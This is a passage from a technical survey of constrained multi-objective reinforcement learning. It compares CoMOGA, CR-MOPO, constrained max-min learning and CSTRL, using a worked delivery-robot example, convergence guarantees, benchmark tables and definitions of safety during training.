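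CoMOGA and CR-MOPO look for policy changes that improve every objective at once. Constrained max-min learning instead uses a weighted sum of the objectives and shifts weight during training towards whichever objective is doing worst.

### When one objective gains at another's expense

The gradient $g_i$ of objective $i$ has one entry for each parameter and points in the direction that raises the objective fastest. A small change $\Delta\theta$ to the parameters changes the objective by about $g_i^\top \Delta\theta$, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Kim and colleagues define a gradient conflict as an update with $g_i^\top \Delta\theta < 0$ for at least one objective, which means the update makes that objective worse.

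Suppose a policy has two parameters and two objectives, with gradients $g_1 = (10, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-3, 4)$. With equal weights, the gradient of the weighted sum points along $(3.5, 2)$. A step of length 1 in that direction is about $(0.87, 0.50)$, which raises the first objective by 8.7 and lowers the second by 0.6. A step of the same length along $(1, 2)$ raises the first by 4.5 and the second by 2.2. Maximizing the weighted sum selects the step that lowers the second objective because its total gain is larger.

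The conflict depends on the gradients' sizes as well as their directions. If we measured the first objective in units 2.5 times as large, its gradient would be $(4, 0)$ and the weighted sum would point along $(0.5, 2)$, which improves both objectives.

Making an objective worse is sometimes the right choice. If the robot is on route C and its user cares mostly about speed, it should give up some energy saving. In problems with finitely many states and actions, training on a weighted sum can reach a Pareto optimal policy even if the objectives conflict along the way. With neural networks, however, training can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

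Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has two parameters, two objectives and one constraint. CoMOGA reaches the optimal set from all four of their starting points. From one of these points, where the first objective has a much larger gradient than the second, the weighted sum ends at a local optimum of the first objective. Gu and colleagues also built their algorithm to avoid conflicts, but they acknowledge recent studies in which weighted sums were competitive, so experiments are needed to determine whether avoiding conflicts is worth the effort.

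### CoMOGA: required improvements

CoMOGA, short for Constrained Multi-Objective Gradient Aggregator, turns each objective into a minimum improvement that the next update must achieve. It then finds the smallest update that achieves all of them and stays within the limits:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^\top \Delta\theta \ge \omega_i e_i \ \text{ for all } i, \qquad J_{C_k} + b_k^\top \Delta\theta \le d_k \ \text{ for all } k.$$

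The matrix $H$ determines how the algorithm measures the size of an update. One choice is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the update changes the policy's action probabilities. $e_i$ is the largest improvement objective $i$ could get from a step of the allowed size if the other objectives and the constraints were ignored, and the preference weight $\omega_i$ sets the share of that improvement the update must achieve. $b_k$ is the gradient of cost $k$, so the last condition uses a linear estimate of the cost after the update. The problem is a quadratic program, which existing software solves quickly. If the solution is longer than the allowed step, CoMOGA shortens it without changing its direction.

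In the example above, take $H$ to be the identity matrix, so that size means ordinary length, and allow steps of length 1. The largest possible improvements are then 10 and 5. With equal preferences, the update must improve the objectives by 5 and 2.5. The smallest update that does so is $(0.5, 1)$, which CoMOGA shortens to $(0.45, 0.89)$. Both objectives still improve, by 4.5 and 2.2, which is slightly less than required.

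If we add a cost with gradient $(4, -1)$ that is 0.5 below its limit, the update $(0.5, 1)$ would raise the cost by 1 and break the limit. The program returns $(0.5, 1.5)$ instead. After shortening, this update raises the objectives by 3.2 and 2.8 and the cost by 0.32.

The estimate is only accurate for small steps, so an update can still push a cost over its limit. CoMOGA then takes a recovery step, which drops the objectives from the program and keeps only the limits. If the cost in the example were 1 above its limit, the recovery step would be about $(-0.24, 0.06)$. It would bring the estimated cost back to the limit but lower the first objective by 2.4. CoMOGA therefore rules out gradient conflicts only while the policy is within its limits.

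CoMOGA serves users with different preferences by training a single network that takes the preference as an input. It samples preferences, computes the updated policy for each, and trains the network to match these policies as closely as possible. After training, a user enters a preference and gets a policy without further learning.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Kim and colleagues state that a slightly modified CoMOGA converges to a safe Pareto optimal policy. Their theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that a strictly safe policy exists, and that $H$ is the Fisher information matrix. The step sizes must also shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

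The proof relies on the fact that the solution of the program is itself a weighted combination of gradients. While the policy is safe, the update has the form

$$\Delta\theta = H^{-1}(g - b), \qquad \text{with } g = \sum_i \nu_i\, g_i \ \text{ and } \ b = \sum_k \lambda_k\, b_k.$$

Here $g$ combines the gradients of the objectives and $b$ those of the costs, and the program determines the weights $\nu_i$ and $\lambda_k$. If the weights on the objectives, rescaled to sum to 1, settle at fixed values, the final policy is the best safe policy for those values.

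Those values may differ from the user's preference. In the two-parameter example without a cost, the user asked for equal weights, but the update $(0.5, 1)$ corresponds to weights of $1/3$ and $2/3$. The theorem guarantees a point on the safe Pareto front, but not necessarily the one the user wanted.

The argument that the weights settle is also weak, because it relies on shrinking step sizes to show that the policy converges. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink to zero but add up to infinity, so a policy could keep drifting. The theorem also covers only one preference at a time, not the network that combines them.

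One variant uses a fixed step size and a small tolerance for violations. After $T$ updates, its average shortfall in the weighted score and average violation are both at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so tightening the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many updates.

An algorithm that never makes any objective worse may be unable to reach the trade-off a user prefers. In the delivery robot example, if an idealised CoMOGA starts on route B, with an outcome of (6, 6), mixing in route A improves both speed and energy saving until the robot reaches the limit at (6.75, 6.25). If it starts on route C instead, at (2, 8), no safe policy is better on both objectives, so the program has no solution and the modified algorithm makes no update. A user who cares only about speed is still left with a speed of 2, because the algorithm will not lower energy saving even when the preference for it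 is zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their trained policies may cover only a narrow part of the safe front.

### CoMOGA in simulation

In two of the six tasks with constraints, a two-legged and a four-legged robot follow speed commands while using little energy. The constraints cover balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. CoMOGA had the largest hypervolume on both robots over five random seeds and met every limit. LP3, Huang and colleagues' method, which learns preferences to meet the limits, did about as well on the four-legged robot but worse on the two-legged one. Kim and colleagues suggest that conflicts matter more for unstable robots, which need a careful balance between objectives.

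The other four tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated navigation problems. In these tasks, one or two robots reach goals and avoid hazards. CoMOGA again had the largest hypervolume in every task and met every limit. LP3 broke a limit in at least one task, and so did PD-MORL, a multi-objective algorithm that Kim and colleagues extended with Lagrange multipliers. CAPQL, which they extended in the same way, met all the limits but performed poorly in the single-robot tasks.

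On six further tasks without constraints, CoMOGA had the largest hypervolume in only three, so part of its advantage may come from how it handles limits. Both parts of the method seem to help on the legged robots, where two further tests each replaced one part. When a weighted sum replaced the required improvements, the policies still met the limits but the hypervolume fell. Replacing the limits in the program with Lagrange multipliers made the costs unstable.

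CoMOGA requires modest extra computation. On the navigation task with a single point-shaped robot, it trained for about 17.5 hours, compared with 24.1 for LP3 and just under 17 for PD-MORL and CAPQL.

Kim and colleagues also measure sparsity, the average squared gap between neighbouring points on a front. CoMOGA had the lowest sparsity on both legged robots, in two of the four navigation tasks and in five of the six unconstrained tasks. But the measure first rescales each front to its own range, so a narrow front with evenly spaced points scores as well as a wide one. Sparsity therefore can't detect the narrow coverage that Kim and colleagues name as CoMOGA's limitation.

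### CR-MOPO: improve or repair

CR-MOPO, short for Constraint-Rectified Multi-Objective Policy Optimization, alternates between two kinds of update. In each round it does the following:

1. Estimate every objective and every cost under the current policy.
2. If every estimated cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, store the policy and update it to improve the objectives.
3. Otherwise, pick any violated constraint and update the policy to lower that cost.

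At the end, the algorithm picks one of the stored policies at random. It extends CRPO, an earlier algorithm that switches between reward and cost in the same way but has only one objective.

For the update in step 2, Gu and colleagues look for the direction that gives the largest improvement to the objective that gains least:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ \min_i \left\{ \xi_i\, g_i^\top \Delta\theta - \frac{\psi_1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta - \frac{\psi_2}{2}\, \lVert \Delta\theta - v_0 \rVert^2 \right\}.$$

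Here $\xi_i$ is the preference weight of objective $i$, $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, and $v_0 = \sum_i \xi_i g_i$ is the update from a plain weighted sum. The setting $\psi_1$ penalises large changes to the policy, and $\psi_2$ penalises departures from the weighted sum.

This reduces conflicts but doesn't rule them out. In the two-parameter example, let $F$ be the identity matrix and let the preferences be equal. With $\psi_1 = \psi_2 = 1$, the update is $(1, 2)$, the same direction as CoMOGA's update. With $\psi_2 = 10$, it is about $(3.0, 2.0)$, which lowers the second objective by 1.1. Any value of $\psi_2$ above 5 produces a conflict in this example, because the update stays too close to the weighted sum.

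The guarantees again apply to finitely many states and actions. They assume that a safe Pareto optimal policy $\pi^*$ exists and bound how far the returned policy $\pi_{\text{out}}$ falls short of it. After $T$ rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_i \bigl(J_i(\pi^*) - J_i(\pi_{\text{out}})\bigr)\right] \le \frac{\tau}{\psi_2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[J_{C_k}(\pi_{\text{out}})\bigr] - d_k \le \tau,$$

where the tolerance $\tau$ is proportional to

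$$\frac{N(1+\psi_2)\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{T}}.$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. (Gu and colleagues write the first bound as a minimum over all weightings of the objectives, which equals the minimum over single objectives.)

Because the first bound takes a minimum over the objectives, it limits only the gap on the objective where $\pi_{\text{out}}$ compares best with $\pi^*$. The policy could still be much worse than $\pi^*$ on all the others.

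The theorem doesn't support avoiding conflicts, either. Its bound on the objectives contains the factor $(1+\psi_2)/\psi_2$, which falls from 11 at $\psi_2 = 0.1$ to 1.1 at $\psi_2 = 10$, so the bound gets tighter as the update gets closer to the plain weighted sum.

The algorithm computes the gradients and their weights from the same noisy samples, which can bias the update. One version of the theorem avoids this by requiring increasingly accurate estimates as training goes on. The other averages the weights over time, but so slowly that they stay almost fixed. With two objectives, 100 state-action pairs and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first update may move the weights at most 0.05% of the way to their new values, and later updates less. Over a million updates, this adds up to under 1%.

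### CR-MOPO against CRPO and LP3

Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Objective MuJoCo, a benchmark in the MuJoCo physics simulator that gives simulated bodies such as a humanoid, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah" several rewards and a cost. The limits apply per step and range from 0.03 for the walker to 0.9 for the humanoid. In most tasks the algorithm ignores the limits for the first 40 epochs (blocks of training), then starts to correct violations. The results therefore concern only the final policies and aren't evidence of safety during training.

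Gu and colleagues compare CR-MOPO with CRPO on the half-cheetah, using a limit of 0.005, which is 20 times tighter than in the main experiment. CRPO has only one objective, so they combine the rewards into one for it. CR-MOPO earned more reward than CRPO and kept the cost lower. A variant called CR-MOPO-S, which keeps the limit but also treats low cost as an extra objective (for example, with a weight of 1), did better still. As in the delivery robot example, a limit alone doesn't reward the agent for going below it. The extra objective does, so the policy stays further from the limit and needs fewer corrections.

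The comparison with LP3 uses two tasks with a cost limit of 1.5. The scores below are approximate.

| Task | Reward | CR-MOPO | LP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Moving | over 600 | about 250 |
| Walker | Height | over 800 | about 800 |
| Humanoid | Moving left | about 600 | about 400 |
| Humanoid | Moving forward | at least 400 | about 300 |

These figures come from the 2025 journal article. The 2024 preprint by Gu and colleagues swaps the two CR-MOPO scores in each task. For the humanoid, CR-MOPO does at least as well as LP3 on both rewards in either version. For the walker, the preprint's scores are over 800 for moving and over 600 for height, which would make CR-MOPO far better than LP3 at moving but possibly worse on height. The journal version is probably the corrected one, but the claim that CR-MOPO is at least as good on both walker rewards depends on the journal's scores.

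Gu and colleagues attribute the advantage to policies that use nearly all of the allowance. They acknowledge that such policies can end up close to the limit and suggest setting a stricter one where that is a concern. CR-MOPO also did better than two established safe-learning algorithms, PCPO and P3O, on two single-reward tasks from another benchmark, OmniSafe.

### Raising the worst-off objective

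CoMOGA and CR-MOPO both need a preference from the user. In some problems the user mainly wants no objective to do badly. A traffic controller, for example, might care most about the road with the longest wait. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, maximise the lowest of the objectives subject to the limits:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_i\ J_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for all } k.$$

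This only makes sense if the objectives share a scale, as waiting times on different roads do. For the delivery robot, we have to assume that a point of speed is worth as much as a point of energy saving. The best safe policy then takes A with probability 0.3, B with 0.6 and C with 0.1. Speed and energy saving both equal 6.5, and the expected cost is exactly 3.

A weighted sum with fixed weights can't single out this policy. Equal weights give the policy the same score as every other point on the front between (6.75, 6.25) and (5.5, 7.5), and any other weights give a corner a higher score.

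The best Lagrange multiplier leaves the same kind of tie as before: at 0.5, all three routes are worth exactly 5 after the penalty.

Park and colleagues solve this by adding a bonus for randomness, equal to a coefficient $\beta$ times the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. With the bonus, the best policy for given weights is unique. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value, including future bonuses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights for the robot shift to about 0.543 on speed, 0.457 on energy saving and 0.539 on cost. The three routes then have values of about 4.85, 4.92 and 4.74, and these small differences give probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A method without the bonus has to alternate between policies to produce this mixture.

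Park and colleagues prove that the bonus can change the best worst-case objective by at most $\beta \log|A|/(1-\gamma)$, which goes to zero as $\beta$ does. For the robot, $\beta = 0.1$ gives exactly the policy we wanted.

### Learning both sets of weights

The algorithm searches for the objective weights $w$ and the constraint weights $u$ together. The objective weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, while the constraint weights only have to be non-negative. For given weights, let $v(s)$ be the best long-run value from state $s$, including the entropy bonus. It satisfies

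$$v(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp\left[\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a) - \sum_k u_k\, c_k(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]\right)\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The dual problem, written with the costs and limits used here, is to find the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] + \sum_k u_k\, d_k,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The function is convex, so it has no local minima to get stuck in. Its slope with respect to $w_i$ is $J_i$, the return of the current policy on objective $i$, and its slope with respect to $u_k$ is $d_k - J_{C_k}$. This gives a simple loop:

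1. Compute $v$ and the corresponding policy for the current weights.
2. Measure the policy's return on each objective and its expected costs.
3. Subtract a small multiple of $J_i$ from each $w_i$, then move the objective weights to the nearest values that are non-negative and sum to 1.
4. Add a small multiple of $J_{C_k} - d_k$ to each $u_k$, and replace negative results with zero.

The objective with the lowest return loses the least in step 3, so it gains weight relative to the others. Step 4 is the familiar update of a Lagrange multiplier. (Other methods smooth the minimum directly, as smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation does.)

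Park and colleagues prove that the error in the weights shrinks by a constant factor in each round, down to a level set by the accuracy of step 1. The proof requires a strictly safe policy and finitely many states and actions. It also requires a state whose actions differ in enough independent ways, so that state must have at least one more action than the total number of objectives and constraints. The robot's best weights are unique, but it fails this condition because it has two objectives, one constraint and only three routes. The traffic controller described below would need at least 18 signal settings to meet this condition. Park and colleagues call the exceptions degenerate, which seems too optimistic for problems with many objectives, but they also give a separate analysis without this assumption.

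### Max-min results under a limit

On small random problems, Park and colleagues computed the exact answer by linear programming and measured each method's error against it. Their method had an error of 0.004. Ignoring the limit raised the error to 0.325, maximising the average objective instead of the worst one raised it to 0.657, and doing both raised it to 1.008. Only the 0.004 figure tests the algorithm, because the baselines solve different problems. Their errors measure how much the fairness rule and the limit change the answer.

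The error was 0.061 at $\beta = 0.1$, fell to 0.004 at $\beta = 0.03$, and rose to 0.021 at $\beta = 0.001$. A smaller $\beta$ means a smaller bonus, which distorts the problem less, but Park and colleagues suggest that it may also slow convergence.

They then tested the method with neural networks on three larger problems:

- *Building.* The agent controls heating and cooling in 23 zones. The objectives are comfort on the bottom, middle and top floors, with a limit of 180 on power use.
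- *Locomotion.* A simulated four-legged "ant" should move fast in two directions, one of which has extra friction. The limit on control effort is 50.
- *Traffic.* The agent controls the lights at a junction with 16 lanes. Each lane's waiting time, with a minus sign, is an objective, and the limit on carbon dioxide emissions is 70,000.

The baselines include two earlier max-min methods that do not enforce limits. One estimates gradients by Gaussian smoothing, which adds random noise to the weights, and the other, ARAM, treats the problem as a game. The table gives the total cost and the return on the worst objective, averaged over five seeds.

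| Method | Building cost (≤ 180) | Worst floor | Ant cost (≤ 50) | Worst direction | Traffic cost (≤ 70,000) | Worst lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 227.8 | 433.9 | 146.5 | 48.2 | 82,698 | −27,523 |
| Average, no limit | 203.7 | 641.5 | 275.3 | 98.8 | 77,757 | −20,434 |
| Average, with limit | 171.4 | 620.9 | 47.8 | 83.0 | 67,887 | −27,830 |
| Max-min, smoothing, no limit | 202.1 | 653.6 | 111.7 | 92.7 | 73,162 | −21,527 |
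| Max-min, ARAM, no limit | 276.9 | 664.3 | 620.7 | 101.3 | 88,748 | −19,700 |
| Constrained max-min | 178.7 | 639.8 | 28.3 | 92.2 | 69,147 | −25,229 |

Only two methods met the limits, and of these, constrained max-min did better on the worst objective in all three problems. It improved comfort on the worst floor by 3%, speed in the worst direction by 11% and waiting time in the worst lane by 9%. The table gives no spread across seeds, so it's hard to say how reliable the 3% is.

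In all three problems, every trained method that ignored the limit did better on the worst objective than constrained max-min. ARAM had the best worst objective each time, but used 54% more power than allowed in the building and more than 12 times the allowed effort in the ant task. Without the limit, the delivery robot could raise its worst objective from 6.5 to 7.25 by taking A three quarters of the time and C otherwise, at a cost of 4.5. These differences show how much keeping the limit lowers the worst objective, so they aren't evidence of a flaw in the constrained method.

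On the ant, constrained max-min may have missed a better policy within the limit. It used only 28.3 of its allowed effort of 50, while the three trained methods without a limit all used more effort and scored higher.

Park and colleagues also switched off parts of the method in the building task. With fixed objective weights, comfort on the worst floor fell from 639.8 to 626.7, while power use stayed within the limit at 178.1. With fixed constraint weights, comfort rose to 653.5, but power use rose to 200.7. With both fixed, comfort was 646.9 and power use was 222.0. Learning the objective weights accounts for most of the gain in comfort, and learning the constraint weights keeps power use within the limit.

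### One policy or a family

The methods ask different things of the user and return different things.

| | CoMOGA | CR-MOPO | Constrained max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| User provides | A preference, after training | A preference, before training | No preference, but objectives on a common scale |
| Training returns | A network that takes any preference | One policy, picked from those that met the limits | One policy that randomises |
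| Response to a violation | An update based on the limits alone | An update that lowers one violated cost | A higher weight on that cost |
| Safe policies assumed to exist | A strictly safe one | A safe Pareto optimal one | A strictly safe one |

Park and colleagues call single policies and families of policies complementary. A family lets a user explore trade-offs, but the user can't tell from it which preference gives the max-min policy. In the earlier delivery robot example, no preference reliably gives it.

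A family of safe policies also doesn't let the user safely change preferences in the middle of an episode. Suppose that under one preference the robot makes three close passes in the first half of a delivery and none in the second, and under another it makes none in the first half and three in the second. Both policies meet the limit of three, but if the user switches from the first to the second halfway through, the robot makes six close passes.

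*Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy* (Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by letting the agent change the weights as the situation changes. A high-level policy draws new weights every five steps, and a low-level controller acts on them. The high-level policy's training objective adds a bonus for varied weights and subtracts a Lagrange penalty for collisions, so the policy should vary the weights freely in open space and restrict them near obstacles.

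Al Ozaibi and colleagues tested this on a simulated point that moves back and forth along a corridor with slowly drifting obstacles, with a limit of two collisions per episode. They applied the limit only in the last stage of training, when the low-level controller no longer changed. The average number of collisions then settled below two, and the agent reached fewer goals. The weight on collisions rose as the agent approached an obstacle and fell after it had passed. This is preliminary evidence from one task and three runs. They cite CR-MOPO and LP3 as methods with fixed weights but don't compare their method with either.

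### Why the scores can't be ranked

The published scores for these methods don't show which is best, because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues score a whole front, Gu and colleagues report each reward separately, and Park and colleagues report the worst objective. Even when Kim and colleagues and Park and colleagues both use a simulated ant, the problems differ. In Kim and colleagues' CoMOGA experiments, the ant has three objectives, including energy, and no limits. In Park and colleagues' max-min experiments, energy is the constraint, and friction slows the ant in one direction.

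Another problem with hypervolume is that it depends on the reference point from which it is measured. Suppose one method finds only the outcome (5.5, 7.5) for the delivery robot, and another finds (6.75, 6.25) and (2, 8). Measured from (0, 0), the areas are 41.25 and about 45.7, so the second method wins. Kim and colleagues instead combine the results of all tested methods and use the lowest value of each objective on the combined front as the reference point. Here that point is (2, 6.25), which gives the first method an area of about 4.4 and the second an area of zero. A front with many points is less sensitive to this choice, but adding or removing one method can still change the scores of all the others.

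LP3 is the only baseline that the CoMOGA and CR-MOPO papers share, and it did worse than the new method in most of their comparisons. But the two papers used different tasks, and in both cases the designers of the competing method ran LP3. A larger lead over LP3 on a walker than on a four-legged robot may be due more to the tasks than to any difference between CoMOGA and CR-MOPO.

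## Can the limits be kept while the agent is still learning?

CoMOGA, CR-MOPO and constrained max-min learning can all exceed a limit during training and correct the violation afterwards. This does no harm in a simulator, but a delivery robot that learns on real streets makes real close passes, which aren't undone if its final policy keeps the limit.

### Four guarantees about training

Researchers use "safe learning" to mean at least four different guarantees. The weakest is that the final policy meets the limits, which is roughly what CR-MOPO offers. A small average violation means the average cost over all episodes is at most slightly above the limit. A bounded total violation means the overruns add up to no more than a fixed amount, however long training lasts. The strongest guarantee is that every policy the agent executes is safe.

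The table illustrates each guarantee with the robot's expected costs over six deliveries, under a limit of 3.

| Expected costs | Average | Total overrun | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 2 | 5.3 | 15 | Safe final policy |
| 6, 0, 6, 0, 6, 0 | 3 | 9, and still growing | Small average violation |
| 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.3 | 6, and no longer growing | Bounded total violation |
| 2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 0 | Every executed policy safe |

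The robot breaks the limit on every other delivery, but the alternating series still averages exactly 3 because each trip by route C cancels an overrun from route A. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that earlier guarantees for primal-dual methods all allowed this cancellation, and that the oscillating multiplier produces it in practice. When the robot trained with a multiplier, its net overrun never exceeded 16 close passes, but if we count only the deliveries above the limit, the overrun after a thousand deliveries was 762.

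Müller and colleagues damp the oscillation by adding a bonus for randomness and a penalty on large multipliers. They prove that the total overrun then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, even when episodes under the limit don't offset those over it. The average overrun per episode therefore tends to zero, but the total may keep growing.

A "bounded violation" can also be one in which costs below the limit cancel out overruns. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves such a bound for an algorithm that doesn't know a safe policy in advance. But it adds up the signed differences between cost and limit, so the alternating series would satisfy its definition. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) counts only the overruns, as do Li and colleagues.

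### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

An agent that only runs policies it already knows to be safe may never collect the data it needs to find better ones. The agent is therefore usually designed to be optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. Suppose after a few trips the robot estimates route A's speed at 8, give or take 2, and its cost at 5, give or take 4. The robot then treats the speed as 10, which makes A worth trying, and the cost as 9, which keeps the robot cautious. Both margins of error shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trips.

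Liu and colleagues adapted this idea from simpler problems with a single state. Their algorithm OptPess-LP repeats a known strictly safe policy until it has enough data, then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. S-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, explores from the first episode by tossing a weighted coin between the known safe policy and a new candidate. Let $g$ be the known expected cost of the safe policy, $d$ the limit and $u$ the pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost. If $u$ is above the limit, the agent uses the safe policy with probability

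$$\psi = \frac{u - d}{u - g},$$

and otherwise it always runs the candidate. The expected cost is then at most $\psi g + (1-\psi)u = d$. With several constraints, the agent uses the largest $\psi$.

Suppose each delivery has 12 steps with at most one close pass per step, and the robot knows that route C has no close passes. At first it must assume that any other policy could have 12, so it takes C with probability $9/12 = 0.75$ and tries something new on one delivery in four. When its pessimistic estimate for A falls to 9 close passes, it can take A on one delivery in three. If its safe policy were B, with 2 close passes per delivery, it could initially try something new on only one delivery in ten.

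The guarantee applies to the expected cost before the coin lands. If the candidate is A and the robot knows that A costs 6, it can choose between A and C with a fair coin on each delivery. The actual costs might still run 6, 0, 6, 0, as in the alternating series. But no delivery has an expected cost above 3 before the flip, whereas a robot that alternates on purpose knows when its next delivery will break the limit. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the estimates' margins of error could be wrong.

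### A scalarisation that reaches the whole front

Li and colleagues extend this approach to several objectives with CSTRL (Constrained Smooth Tchebycheff Reinforcement Learning). They need a way to pick one point on the safe Pareto front for each preference. Let $J_i^*$ be the best value of objective $i$ that any safe policy can reach, and $w_i$ the preference weight. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation picks the safe policy that minimises

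$$\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(\frac{w_i\,(J_i^* + \iota - J_i(\pi))}{\mu}\right).$$

The constant $\iota$, which is positive and at most 1, keeps every gap above zero. The smoothing parameter $\mu$ determines how much the largest weighted gap dominates, and as $\mu$ approaches zero, only that gap counts.

For the robot, the best safe speed is 6.75 and the best safe energy saving is 8. With equal weights, the scalarisation gives the outcome (5.875, 7.125), which is 0.875 below the best safe value on each objective. The policy takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.425, 0.225 and 0.35, at a cost of exactly 3. This outcome lies in the middle of an edge of the front, so a weighted sum can at best score it equal to the other points on that edge.

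The proof that the scalarisation reaches every point has two parts. If all weights are positive, the chosen policy must be safe Pareto optimal, because a policy that dominated it would shrink at least one exponential term without increasing any other. Conversely, every point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights. Because the safe outcomes form a polytope, a flat surface touches the point with all the safe outcomes on one side, and it slopes so that every objective trades off against the others. The scalarisation has curved level sets, and Li and colleagues show that some choice of weights makes one of them touch the surface at exactly that point, so no other safe outcome can score better. They also prove that all optimal policies for a given set of positive weights have the same objective values. Like the polytope, this result requires policies that can randomise.

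### CSTRL step by step

The scalarisation depends on the best safe values $J_i^*$, which the agent doesn't know. CSTRL therefore trains one auxiliary policy for each objective alongside the main policy, and each learning episode consists of $N+1$ runs. For the delivery robot, that means three deliveries. The main policy changes as follows:

1. Estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from earlier runs, with a margin of error for each.
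2. Add the margin of error to every reward estimate. Combine the objectives into one reward, using the preference weights and a second set of weights that changes during training.
3. Multiply each entry of the occupancy measure by $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is the combined reward for that state and action and $\eta$ is the step size. This is a mirror-ascent update, and it shifts visits towards actions that look rewarding.
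4. Replace the result with the closest occupancy measure that is possible under plausible transition probabilities and meets the limits at the lowest plausible costs.
5. Estimate the highest plausible cost of the resulting policy, and toss the coin between it and the known safe policy.
6. Increase the changing weights on objectives that are furthest below their estimated best safe values, taking the preference into account.

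Suppose the robot takes each route a third of the time, the combined rewards are 8.2, 6 and 4.4, and $\eta = 0.1$. Step 3 changes the probabilities to about 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. The expected cost is now 3.06, so if the costs were known exactly, step 4 would move a little probability away from A.

Step 4 also uses optimistic estimates of costs, so that the agent doesn't rule out a safe policy merely because it has little data about it. The pessimistic estimate in step 5 then limits how often the agent may run a candidate that could be unsafe.

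The auxiliary policies go through the same steps, each with its own objective, and are also safe. At the end, CSTRL averages the occupancy measures of all the main policies it executed and converts the average into a single policy, which is safe because an average of safe occupancy measures is also safe.

However, Li and colleagues define this average with the true transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. The delivery robot makes only one decision, so it can simply average its probabilities. In larger problems, the agent would have to use estimates, and the safety theorem doesn't account for their error. The agent could instead pick one of the executed policies at random for each episode, which has the same expected rewards and costs as the single averaged policy, but Li and colleagues present the single policy as an improvement on such mixtures.

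Most of CSTRL's safety mechanism comes from S-OPS, including the generous test in step 4 and the coin flip in step 5. Stradi and colleagues designed S-OPS for a single objective that may change arbitrarily between episodes. This suits CSTRL, whose combined reward changes whenever the weights do. CSTRL adds the scalarisation and the auxiliary policies, and also covers limits on the expected cost at a single step.

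### Explore once, plan for any preference

CSTRL has to learn again if the user changes the preference. PF-CSTRL, the preference-free version, separates exploration from planning. During exploration, the agent ignores the objectives and earns a reward for visiting states and actions where its estimates are uncertain. It uses the same coin toss to stay safe, and each episode is a single run.

Once a user states a preference, PF-CSTRL computes a policy from the stored data without any further deliveries, again using optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs. If the data leave a candidate's cost uncertain, the planned policy still uses the known safe policy some of the time.

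Li and colleagues measure error as the gap in scalarised value between the returned policy and the best safe policy. For CSTRL, the error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of learning episodes. For PF-CSTRL, it is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T} + 1/\sqrt{K}$, where $T$ is the number of exploration episodes and $K$ is the number of planning iterations, which require computing time but no deliveries. More planning shrinks only the second term, so it can't make up for too little exploration.

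These rates leave out large constants. The main term for CSTRL is

$$\frac{H^2}{(d-g)^2}\, H^3 |S|^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{|A|}{T}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. With 12 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and a margin of 3, this term only falls below 1 after about $3 \times 10^{15}$ episodes, even without the logarithmic factors. For PF-CSTRL, the corresponding term is $H\sqrt{|S|} = 120$ times as large. Such worst-case bounds usually overstate the data an algorithm needs, but Li and colleagues report no experiments, so there is no evidence of how quickly either algorithm learns in practice.

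This bound depends heavily on the margin of the known safe policy. Starting from route B instead of C cuts the margin from 3 to 1 and makes the term nine times as large, so the same guarantee needs 81 times as many episodes. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) proves that a small margin worsens the bound for S-OPS only in proportion to one over the margin, rather than one over its square. CSTRL uses the same coin toss, so its bound can probably be tightened too.

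### When the agent knows less

Both algorithms require finitely many states and actions, and an agent that observes its state. They also require a strictly safe policy whose expected costs the agent knows. Li and colleagues drop the last two requirements one at a time.

If the agent knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can measure them by running the policy repeatedly. It stops when the measured costs are clearly below the limits, and then uses a cautious upper estimate in place of the true cost. Every policy it runs is still safe, and the only drawback is a delay. For a robot that plans a million deliveries and accepts a 5% chance of error, the bound on this delay is about 2,300 deliveries if the safe policy is C and 21,000 if it is B.

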